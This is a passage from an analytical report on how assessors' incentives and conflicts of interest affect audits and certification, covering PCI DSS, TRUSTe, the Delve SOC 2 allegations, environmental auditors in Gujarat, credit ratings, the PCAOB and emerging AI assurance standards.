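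Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment, although the scans of the test shop cost only $1,198. The closest later work, *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025), compares the enforcement of PCI DSS with that of three sets of laws on health data, privacy and network security. Park and Hastings cite figures from Verizon, itself a QSA, showing that full compliance with PCI DSS fell from 43.4% of organisations in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. They attribute the last drop to preparations for the new version of the standard.

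Verizon's figures are some evidence against lax assessment, because Verizon found most companies short of the standard at interim checks, before the final report. The figures do not show how strictly it assessed those companies after they had made corrections.

Park and Hastings put more blame on the acquiring banks, which may lose merchants as customers if they are harsh. That would repeat the client-pays problem at the level of the banks. Their evidence for this is thin. They estimate that 92% of organisations obey the American health privacy law, based largely on how few penalties the government imposed, a method that would put compliance at 100% if the government punished nobody.

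### Heartland and Target

Thieves have stolen card data from many companies that held PCI certificates. The two best-known cases in the United States both involved Trustwave.

Trustwave certified Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, in April 2008. In January 2009 Heartland announced that criminals had been collecting card numbers from its network, and prosecutors later put the total at about 130 million. According to the indictment of Albert Gonzalez, who led the thieves, they got in through SQL injection in late December 2007, so the weakness existed before Trustwave signed its report. The timing counts against Trustwave, but the thieves first entered Heartland's corporate network and only later reached the payment system, and an assessment might properly have covered only the payment system.

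Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said in 2009 that its assessors' audits had been of no value. Two of Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued Trustwave in 2018 for the $30 million they had paid out. Trustwave denied the claims and asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed nothing. No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether the assessment was lax.

Target, the American retailer, had passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later thieves used a refrigeration contractor's password to enter its network, put malicious software on its tills and took the details of 40 million cards. Rahaman and colleagues cite the case as a reason to ask how well the standard is enforced. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave had missed weaknesses in Target's systems and had been monitoring the network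 during the theft. Trustwave said it had never monitored Target's network, and both banks withdrew their suits within days.

The alleged monitoring would have given Trustwave a second source of income from Target and a reason not to criticise its own service. The banks dropped the claim before anyone tested it, so it is not evidence of a conflict or a lax assessment.

Outsiders have learned very little about assessors from these lawsuits. A bank that relied on a certificate it did not pay for has no contract with the assessor, and when a suit is settled or withdrawn, the assessor's working papers stay private.

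### Why breaches prove so little

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 companies handle card data and 9,000 of them hold certificates. In one year, thieves break into 1% of the certified companies and 5% of the others. That makes 90 certified victims and 50 uncertified ones. Nearly two-thirds of the victims held a certificate, even though a certified company was only one-fifth as likely to be a victim.

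An investigator could not tell from the count of 90 breaches alone whether any of the assessments had been lax. Even if all 9,000 were sound, there could be 90 breaches, because no standard stops every thief. There could also be 90 if 1,000 of the assessments were lax and thieves broke into 3% of those companies (30) and 0.75% of the other 8,000 (60).

To do so, the investigator would have to repeat part of the assessment for the victims and for some certified companies that were not breached. In the second situation, a third of the victims had a lax assessment, compared with one in nine of all certified companies. A gap of that size would be good evidence that lax assessment was letting thieves in. Nobody has published such a comparison.

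### "Not compliant at the time"

After a breach at a certified company, the card brands usually say that the company was not really compliant. In 2009, after the Heartland breach, Visa's chief risk officer said that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors that March and restored it within two months.

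The brands base these judgments on forensic investigations, which their rules require after a serious breach. An approved investigator examines the company's systems and compares them with the standard. PCI DSS has hundreds of detailed requirements, and a large company is unlikely to meet all of them every day of the year. An investigator who already knows how the thieves got in will almost always find a requirement the company had broken. Hardly any breach could therefore have disproved Visa's claim, though the claim may well have been accurate.

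These findings help the brands by protecting the standard's reputation and strengthening their case for making the merchant's bank pay for the fraud. The bank normally passes that cost on to the merchant. The findings don't show whether the fault existed on the day of the assessment or appeared later, so a merchant and its assessor can each cite the same forensic report to blame the other.

If certified companies are repeatedly found to be non-compliant, either the assessments are unreliable or compliance lapses soon after them. Which explanation is right matters less to those who rely on certificates than it does in court, because in both cases last year's certificate is weak evidence of a company's security today.

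### Nine assessors and the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 4–0 to order nine QSAs, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Verizon and Mandiant, to answer questions for a study. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing a company of anything. Kelley Drye's *FTC Requests Auditors' Data on PCI Data Security Assessments* (2016) pointed out that some merchants held PCI certificates when their systems were breached.

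The orders covered much of the information an outsider would need to judge how strict each assessor was. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, each QSA had 45 days to report how many assessments it did each year, what percentage of clients it found compliant, how it set its prices and how much it earned from the work. Each QSA also had to hand over at least two of its assessments from 2015.

A pass rate alone would have been almost useless, as it was for the Common Criteria laboratories, because a QSA can let a client fix every problem before writing the report. The FTC seems to have anticipated this. It asked whether QSAs gave clients that chance, showed them drafts, and changed the drafts in response. Those changes could include both correcting a mistake and deleting a true finding at a client's urging, so the commission would still have needed to compare the drafts.

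The orders also asked about QSAs that investigate breaches. Such a firm has a conflict of interest if it assessed the merchant that was breached, because it can protect itself by concluding that the merchant fell out of compliance after the assessment. The commission asked for any policies on this conflict, according to Alston & Bird, and about lawsuits and official inquiries over the firms' PCI work, according to Kelley Drye.

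The FTC said it would use the answers to study the state of PCI assessments. It does not appear to have published any findings in the ten years since. An agency may drop a study because it found nothing alarming, its priorities changed or the answers were too confidential to release, so the lack of published findings is not evidence that the assessments were either lax or rigorous.

### TRUSTe

TRUSTe sold websites a seal they could display to show that they met its standard for handling personal information, and visitors relied on the seal.

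Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School argued in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. He looked up more than 500,000 popular sites in SiteAdvisor, a service that used robots to check websites for spam and harmful downloads. He reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that SiteAdvisor marked 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

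His explanation was adverse selection. Dubious sites are keener to apply for a seal because they gain a lot from it, while honest, well-known shops gain little. Unless the certifier checks carefully and rejects the dubious sites, the sites with seals end up worse than average.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. According to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006), TRUSTe also claimed that the study's method was faulty and that many of the worst sites had already lost the seal.

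TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate and Edelman's figure of 5.4% untrustworthy sites among those certified can both be right, and the share of untrustworthy applicants TRUSTe caught could still be anywhere from zero to about 70%. Out of 1,000 applicants, TRUSTe would reject 120 and certify 880, of which about 48 would be untrustworthy. If all 120 rejected sites were also untrustworthy, TRUSTe caught about 70% of the untrustworthy applicants. That would be a respectable result, though it would mean that a sixth of all applicants were untrustworthy. If the 120 were all trustworthy sites rejected for other reasons, such as badly written privacy policies, TRUSTe caught none of the untrustworthy applicants.

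The two tests also measured different things. SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful software, while TRUSTe's standard was about giving people an informed choice over the use of their data. A site could in principle get people's permission to flood them with advertising and then do so. An assessor who passed that site would be applying a weak standard correctly rather than assessing it laxly. Edelman's study is therefore strong evidence that the seal was a poor guide for visitors but only moderate evidence that TRUSTe failed to apply its own rules.

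Better evidence on that point came from the FTC, which in November 2014 announced a settlement with TRUSTe over the company's promise to re-examine every certified site each year. The commission said that from 2006 to 2013 TRUSTe skipped this review in more than 1,000 cases while telling the public it was done annually. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The case did not establish how many of those sites would have passed a proper review. But an assessor that renews a certificate without a review has no basis for renewing it, and a difficult test or an ambiguous rule does not explain the failure here.

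Edelman (2006) thought certifiers were unlikely to enforce tough rules because they earned money for each certificate they issued and nothing for turning an applicant away. That argument is reasonable, but client payment can't fully explain the difference he found between TRUSTe and a rival seal, BBBOnline. BBBOnline also charged the sites it certified, yet it had stricter requirements and seemed to be of some positive value to visitors. The skipped reviews have a simpler commercial explanation, since TRUSTe saved the cost of the work and kept the customer.

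### The Delve allegations

The dispute over SOC 2 has been about whether some reports describe a real examination. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that is supposed to use AI to prepare companies for SOC 2 and other assessments in days instead of months. It raised money in 2025 at a valuation of $300 million and told the business magazine Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

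On 18 March 2026 an anonymous author, Deepdelver (2026), published *Delve*, which accused the company of only "creating the appearance of compliance". According to Sherry's Inc. article, *The Delve Scandal*, Deepdelver alleged that Delve had produced fraudulent audit reports, invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and relied on Indian "certification mills" that approved reports without proper checks. The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet that allegedly linked to hundreds of customers' SOC 2 reports, with the same wording in each.

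Delve denied the accusations. According to Sherry, the company said on 20 March that most compliance software starts from standard templates, that customers finish their own documents, and that they can choose any auditor or take one from Delve's network of independent, accredited firms. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, an early investor in Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one of Delve's founders described as "parting ways".

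Identical wording is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two companies that use the same cloud provider and the same template may honestly describe a control in the same words. Identical descriptions of what an auditor tested and found would be much harder to explain. Deepdelver claims to be a former customer, but some people suspected a competitor, and either is hard to check because Deepdelver is anonymous.

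The customers' own reviews may be more informative. Wispr Flow, which had used Delve, said publicly on 19 March that an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation" and that it was fixing them. This is consistent with a lax assessment, but it does not show that the gaps existed when the auditor signed the report, or that the auditor should have noticed them. Another customer, Bland, hired an independent auditor to re-examine everything, which would be a back-check if Bland published the result.

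If the allegations are true, this case would connect laxity to a conflict more directly than any other here. The auditors in Delve's network would depend on Delve for clients, and Delve had promised those clients a fast process. An auditor that kept finding problems would slow that process and might get fewer referrals. Neither Inc. nor The Tech reported that a court, a regulator or the AICPA had made a finding against Delve or its auditors. The Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, called the situation "still unfolding" and treated it mainly as a warning to companies that accept SOC 2 reports from their suppliers.

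### How strong each piece of evidence is

| Evidence | Does it show lax assessment? | Does it tie the laxity to a conflict of interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners that passed an open database | Strong: they found the fault and excused it | No: the customer chose all six, so there is nothing to compare |
| Flaws that every scanner missed | Moderate: free tools found two, but others may have been too hard | No |
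| Flaws on 1,203 live sites | Weak: the researchers assumed that the sites held certificates | No |
| Heartland | Moderate: the weakness came before the certificate but may have been outside its scope | No |
| Target | Weak: a breach two months after a certificate | No: the banks withdrew the claim about monitoring |
| FTC orders to nine QSAs | None: no published findings | None |
| Edelman's study of TRUSTe | Moderate: the standard may have been at fault | Weak: BBBOnline had the same kind of customer but did better |
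| TRUSTe's skipped reviews | Strong: more than 1,000 renewals without the promised check | Weak: it saved work, but nobody showed that it feared losing clients |
| Delve | Unproven allegations | Possibly strong if true, through auditors' reliance on referrals |

The two strong results both show assessors failing to follow explicit instructions, which is the easiest kind of laxity to prove. Neither involves a QSA's judgment call, where influence over the assessor would help a client most and be hardest to see.

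Researchers could adapt the scanner experiment to test for that influence by building one flawed shop and having each company scan it twice, once for a merchant and once for a bank that promised to choose all future scanners for its merchants. If the same company excused an open database when the merchant ordered the scan but failed the shop for it when the bank did, the customer's power to choose would be the likely reason.

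## Experiments and reforms that changed who pays, who chooses and who writes the rules

In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) stopped some factories from choosing and paying their own environmental auditors, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. Their paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that changing assessors' incentives can make assessments much more accurate, but nobody has tested this in a security scheme.

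### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the group that the researchers studied hired a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

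The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for new rules:

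- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

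The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked some of these plants too, without telling the auditors in advance.

At those plants, auditors reported that 93% of readings for particles in chimney gas were within the legal limit, but only 41% of the back-checks were. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, the range labelled "just under" in the table.

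| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Some of the invented figures made several clients' plants look much dirtier than they were, presumably because making up a figure just under the limit was less work for auditors than measuring a very low one. Saving effort was therefore part of the problem, as it was when TRUSTe skipped its yearly reviews.

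False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at their other plants, so better auditors joining the programme can't explain the drop.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

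The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. More accurate assessments would probably do little to improve security in a scheme whose owner seldom acts on bad results.

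### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each measure separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. An auditor paid a generous fixed fee without back-checks could keep the extra money. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

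The evidence on two of the measures, pay for accuracy and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at the assigned plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. They also found that auditors who had recently been back-checked at an ordinary plant reported more accurately at such plants. They call this result tentative, but it matters for security because most scheme owners could add back-checks far more easily than take over the hiring of assessors.

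The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they warned that these figures rely on strong assumptions. They followed the plants for only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the arrangement had lasted longer.

### Using the Gujarat reforms in security

The Gujarat results should apply best to website scans, because a second scan is cheap and would test the same website against the same list of flaws. An acquiring bank could assign scanning companies to its merchants, pay the companies from a pool and order a second scan of one merchant in five.

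A full PCI assessment or a Common Criteria evaluation relies more on judgment and costs far more to repeat, so an overseer would have to select a few important tests to back-check.

The frequency of checks matters too. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a Gujarat auditor visiting ten plants in a season had about a 90% chance of at least one. The EUCC, the European scheme for certifying products, requires authorities to check only 4% of certificates a year. If the authorities chose at random, a laboratory responsible for ten certificates would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one check. But they choose by risk, so a laboratory they already suspected would be more likely to be checked.

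Random assignment would also cause problems that hardly arose in Gujarat. An environmental auditor can measure an unfamiliar plant's waste water in a day, but a security assessor may need weeks to understand a client's network. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's books. Longer assignments would make sense in security too, though they would give the assessor and client more time to grow close.

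The fee would also matter. The researchers paid nearly twice the usual price, and a scheme owner that assigned assessors but paid them little might get even more superficial work than the market provides. Even with a good fee, the reforms might help less in security if the main problem there is lenient judgment rather than the invented numbers found in Gujarat.

### Credit ratings before and after borrowers paid

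A change in the credit rating market provides evidence about the effect of who pays, considered on its own. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors, who rely on the ratings, originally paid for them. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. When only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy can't explain why the gap closed, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

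The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P had a conflict of interest.

The fee seems to have influenced S&P even though borrowers were not replacing a strict agency with a lenient one, since every bond in the comparison had ratings from both agencies. A merchant or software vendor who can drop a strict assessor probably has more influence than those borrowers did.

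However, higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. After the switch, the agencies that borrowers paid also became relatively better at predicting defaults. The suggested reason is that borrowers share more private information with agencies they hire.

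Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency could learn more about its clients and still favour the ones that paid most. There is good evidence that S&P's ratings rose, but it isn't clear that investors were worse off. Security assessors also depend on their clients' cooperation, so a scheme owner that stopped clients from paying their assessors might need new rules to make clients hand over evidence.

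Later evidence fits the conflict explanation better. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, the agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of security was earning them the most. In 2005, rating complex packages of loans earned them two and a half times as much as rating corporate bonds, but by 2009 rating corporate bonds earned them more.

Making the relying party pay can create a different conflict. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so those investors welcome a generous rating on a bond they want to buy. A government agency that already depends on a cloud service may want it certified for a similar reason, as the Justice Department did with Microsoft's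 GCC High. Payment by relying parties works better when they care more about an accurate assessment than a favorable one.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Unlike the Gujarat experiment and the rating-agency reforms, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed who wrote the standard. It is the closest precedent for taking standard-writing away from assessors. Until the US Congress passed it, the AICPA wrote the standards for auditing listed companies, and the large audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen, published a month after Enron went bankrupt, found that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of good work.

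The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation with five members. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, and none may share in an audit firm's profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, appoints the members and must approve the board's budget and rule changes, according to Ho in *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board "Back to Basics"*.

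Congress then gave the board the power to set auditing standards. In 2003 the board adopted the AICPA's existing standards as a starting point, so the text changed little at first, and some of those standards remained in force for about two decades.

The board also decides which firms may audit listed companies, and it can investigate and fine them. It must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years.

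A levy on listed companies and securities brokers pays for most of the PCAOB's work. The 2026 levy was $306 million, and companies owed $280.3 million of it, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. A company cannot lower its share by choosing a more lenient overseer, and the board loses little income when it removes an audit firm. The PCI Council, by contrast, gets part of its income from the assessors it approves.

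Besides limiting consulting, the act required the lead partner on each audit to rotate and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. These directors have less reason to want a lenient auditor, but they still work for the company, which still pays the auditor and can replace it. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had testified for compulsory rotation of audit firms, which Congress did not adopt.

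Sarbanes-Oxley therefore removed most of the conflict of interest created by auditors writing their own standards and ended the overseer's financial dependence on audit firms, but clients still pay their auditors. Its lessons apply more to SOC 2 than to CMMC and FedRAMP, whose standards already come mainly from government.

### Whether inspections improved audits

In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms whose governments kept its inspectors out. The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These differences suggest that auditors become stricter when someone may check their work, even if the client still pays.

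In a 2020 study, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett examined how investors responded to audit inspections, which began at different times for different audit firms. They found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's profit figures once its auditor came under the inspection regime, apparently because investors trusted the figures more.

Both studies rely on indirect measures, since neither could repeat the audits. They also can't isolate the effect of having a public board write the standards. Congress moved standard-setting to the board for all listed companies at once, so researchers have no similar group of audits that stayed under the old arrangement. The evidence for outside inspection is much stronger than for ending the profession's right to write the rules.

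The board's own inspection results are harder to interpret. PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a critique of the budget on the board's website, notes that deficiency rates had fallen for two years and asks whether that should mean a smaller budget. Fewer deficiencies could mean that audits improved, but also that inspectors were more lenient or selected easier audits. The critique also mentions signs that the board may have been inspecting fewer audits.

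### The stolen inspection plans

KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, tried to improve its inspection results by cheating. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) explains that the firm had done badly in earlier inspections. Senior staff obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, then oversaw changes to working papers for audits KPMG had already finished. KPMG admitted these facts.

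Some of the information came from inside the board. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that prosecutors accused Cynthia Holder, a former inspections leader, of passing plans to KPMG before she left the board to join the firm in 2015. They said a former colleague there sent her more afterwards.

Holder pleaded guilty and served an eight-month sentence. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in a separate case that a regulator's confidential information was not "property" under the wire fraud law. By March 2024 courts had cancelled her convictions and those of three others who had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had dropped the charges against two men convicted at trial. These reversals did not undo KPMG's penalty or admissions. The PCAOB (2022) separately fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people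 involved.

KPMG would hardly have taken this risk if inspections had no consequences, so the scandal is some evidence that firms take them seriously. It also shows a weakness in inspecting paperwork, because a firm that knows which files the inspectors want can improve the files without improving the audits. The colleges in Gujarat took new samples of smoke and waste water, which an auditor could not alter. A security overseer should likewise read the assessor's report and repeat some tests on the live system, and it should keep secret which clients it will check until the last moment.

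The SEC found that KPMG's auditors had also cheated on training exams, including some that an earlier SEC order had required. They shared answers, and some lowered the pass mark by editing a number in a web link. A few passed this way with less than 25% of their answers correct. An overseer that orders extra training to remedy poor assessments needs a way to check that the assessors have learned from it.

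### Fewer firms and less expertise

Stricter oversight can drive assessors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Losing them probably improved the average audit, although small companies had fewer firms to choose from. That would matter more in a security scheme already short of assessors.

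Critics of the PCAOB also object that it lets people who don't audit write the auditing rules. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* describes a proposal to take standard-setting away from the lawyers who have usually run the board and give it to someone else. The objection has some merit, since no more than two of the board's five members can be accountants, but the board can hire as many experienced auditors as it can afford.

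The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) paid its chair $672,676 and its other members $546,891 each in 2025, partly to attract people from the private sector, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The SEC cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42% for 2026, and called this fiscal discipline. Lower pay makes it harder to compete with audit firms for experts, and may make a later job at one of those firms more tempting.

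### The board in 2026

A public board can end up serving the industry or following the politics of whoever appoints it. The PCAOB's strictness has varied with its leaders. William Duhnke, who chaired it from 2018 to 2021, abolished its two advisory groups, and inspection findings and penalties fell. Erica Williams, who took over in 2022, imposed larger penalties and updated a record seven standards in three years, as Bloomberg Government reported.

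Williams left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair's Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025). The board's annual budget was then about $400 million. In 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, as chair, along with three new members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes the appointments as part of Atkins's "back to basics" approach to regulation.

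By June, PCAOB chair Logothetis had outlined plans to overhaul inspections and the board's new quality control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). That plan stands out because investors are the main group relying on audits. The board's 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

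Other changes went in the opposite direction. Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, reported that the PCAOB held its first public consultation on which standards to work on. In November the board created five specialist enforcement units, including one for the global audit networks, according to Bramwell (2026) in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*.

The PCAOB also stripped 97 audit firms of their registration that month, the largest group in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). That number alone does not show that the board has become stricter about poor audits, because the board can also remove firms that stop filing annual reports and paying fees.

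These events do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because they show a shift that audit firms may well welcome but not that the firms caused it. Atkins had criticised the board's salaries years earlier as an SEC commissioner, and he described the budget cut as a check on the board's considerable authority over audit firms. A sincere belief that the rules had become too burdensome could explain most of the changes.

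The proposal to move standard-setting would matter more than the budget cuts. If the SEC gave the job back to the accounting profession, it would restore the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 2002. The result would be less risky than the old system because the board could still inspect and punish firms, but its inspectors would be enforcing rules written by the auditors' own profession.

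## Who writes the standards and who assesses in AI

US auditors wrote their own standards for decades before Congress gave the job to a public board. AI assurance means testing, auditing or certifying AI systems and their developers so that others can rely on the result. The field is so new that no one has settled who should write its standards. As of December 2026, certifiers, accountants, start-ups, research non-profits and AI developers are helping to write them, and several of these organisations also carry out the assessments.

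### BSI and the international standards

The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and records, so a certificate reveals little about any particular AI system. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company with excellent paperwork can still use a hiring model that produces biased results. Brown writes for BABL AI, a firm that sells audits of AI systems themselves, but the point follows from what the standard covers.

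BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It convened the British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for firms that certify companies against 42001. When BSI (2025) announced 42006, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. In the same announcement, BSI named KPMG Australia as a company it had certified and cited its own survey, in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them.

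BSI says its work as the national standards body is separate from its commercial services, and in Britain it certifies companies through a subsidiary. That separation should keep the certification business from directing the drafters, but the whole group still gains when a new standard creates demand for certificates. Britain was only one of many countries involved in 42006, so BSI could not have settled the text alone. The announcement does not name the British experts, so readers cannot tell how many of them worked for certifiers.

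ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), is strict about self-review. A certifier may not sell its 42001 clients consulting on how they manage AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if the information is generic, and it may point out room for improvement during an audit if it recommends no specific solution. These rules are closer to CMMC's ban on advice than to FedRAMP's permission for it. The clause on conflicts of interest contains nothing about certifiers who help write the standards.

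Two other parts of 42006 affect certifiers' costs and income. One is a mandatory annex on how long an audit should take, which together with its worked examples fills 14 of the document's 31 pages. Rules on audit time can stop a certifier from winning clients with a hurried, cheap audit of the kind common in Gujarat, but they also guarantee certifiers a certain number of billable days. The other part requires a certifier to hold insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This protects anyone harmed by a careless audit, but a small certifier may struggle to buy enough cover to take on a very large client. Both rules have a sound public purpose, and both could suit large, established certifiers. Only the drafts and comments could show who asked for them.

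### The European committee

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21.

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% for civil society organisations. The group argued that large technology companies were in effect setting their own rules.

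Committee headcounts are a poor measure of who controls a standard. National standards bodies vote on the final text, and the European Commission can decline to give it legal effect. Organisations representing consumers and workers also take part, but have no vote. These checks are a good answer to the claim that companies can outvote everyone else, but a weaker one to concerns about drafting, which happens before any vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that small groups of experts already active on the committee would finish the most delayed drafts, so the membership of those groups may matter more than that of the whole committee.

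It is also hard to learn much about assessors from the count, because it combines AI vendors with consultancies and many other businesses. Assessors' interests could differ from vendors'. For certain biometric systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, a developer may assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards, but otherwise it must hire a notified body, the EU's term for an officially approved assessor. A notified body could therefore earn more if the standards were late or incomplete.

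European law encourages assessors to help write standards. The AI Act requires notified bodies to take part in European standards organisations, directly or through a representative, or at least to keep up with the relevant standards. It also bars them from consulting on the systems they assess. Legislators evidently thought assessors' help with drafting was useful, even though they saw self-review as a danger.

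### Auditors who supply their own criteria

An assessor has the most freedom when no detailed standard exists. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit that covers, among other things, the systems that recommend and moderate content. The Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000, an international accountancy standard for audits of things other than past financial results. Brown says BABL AI's advocacy helped push the Commission toward ISAE 3000, and thinks the result showed the choice was right.

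Here an assessor openly takes credit for influencing the rules of its own trade. ISAE 3000 favours firms that already know it, particularly accountants, but it also requires auditors to be independent and competent and to have enough evidence. The firms best able to test an algorithm often lack assurance training, as Brown notes, so relying on an established method may have kept the Commission from inventing a worse one.

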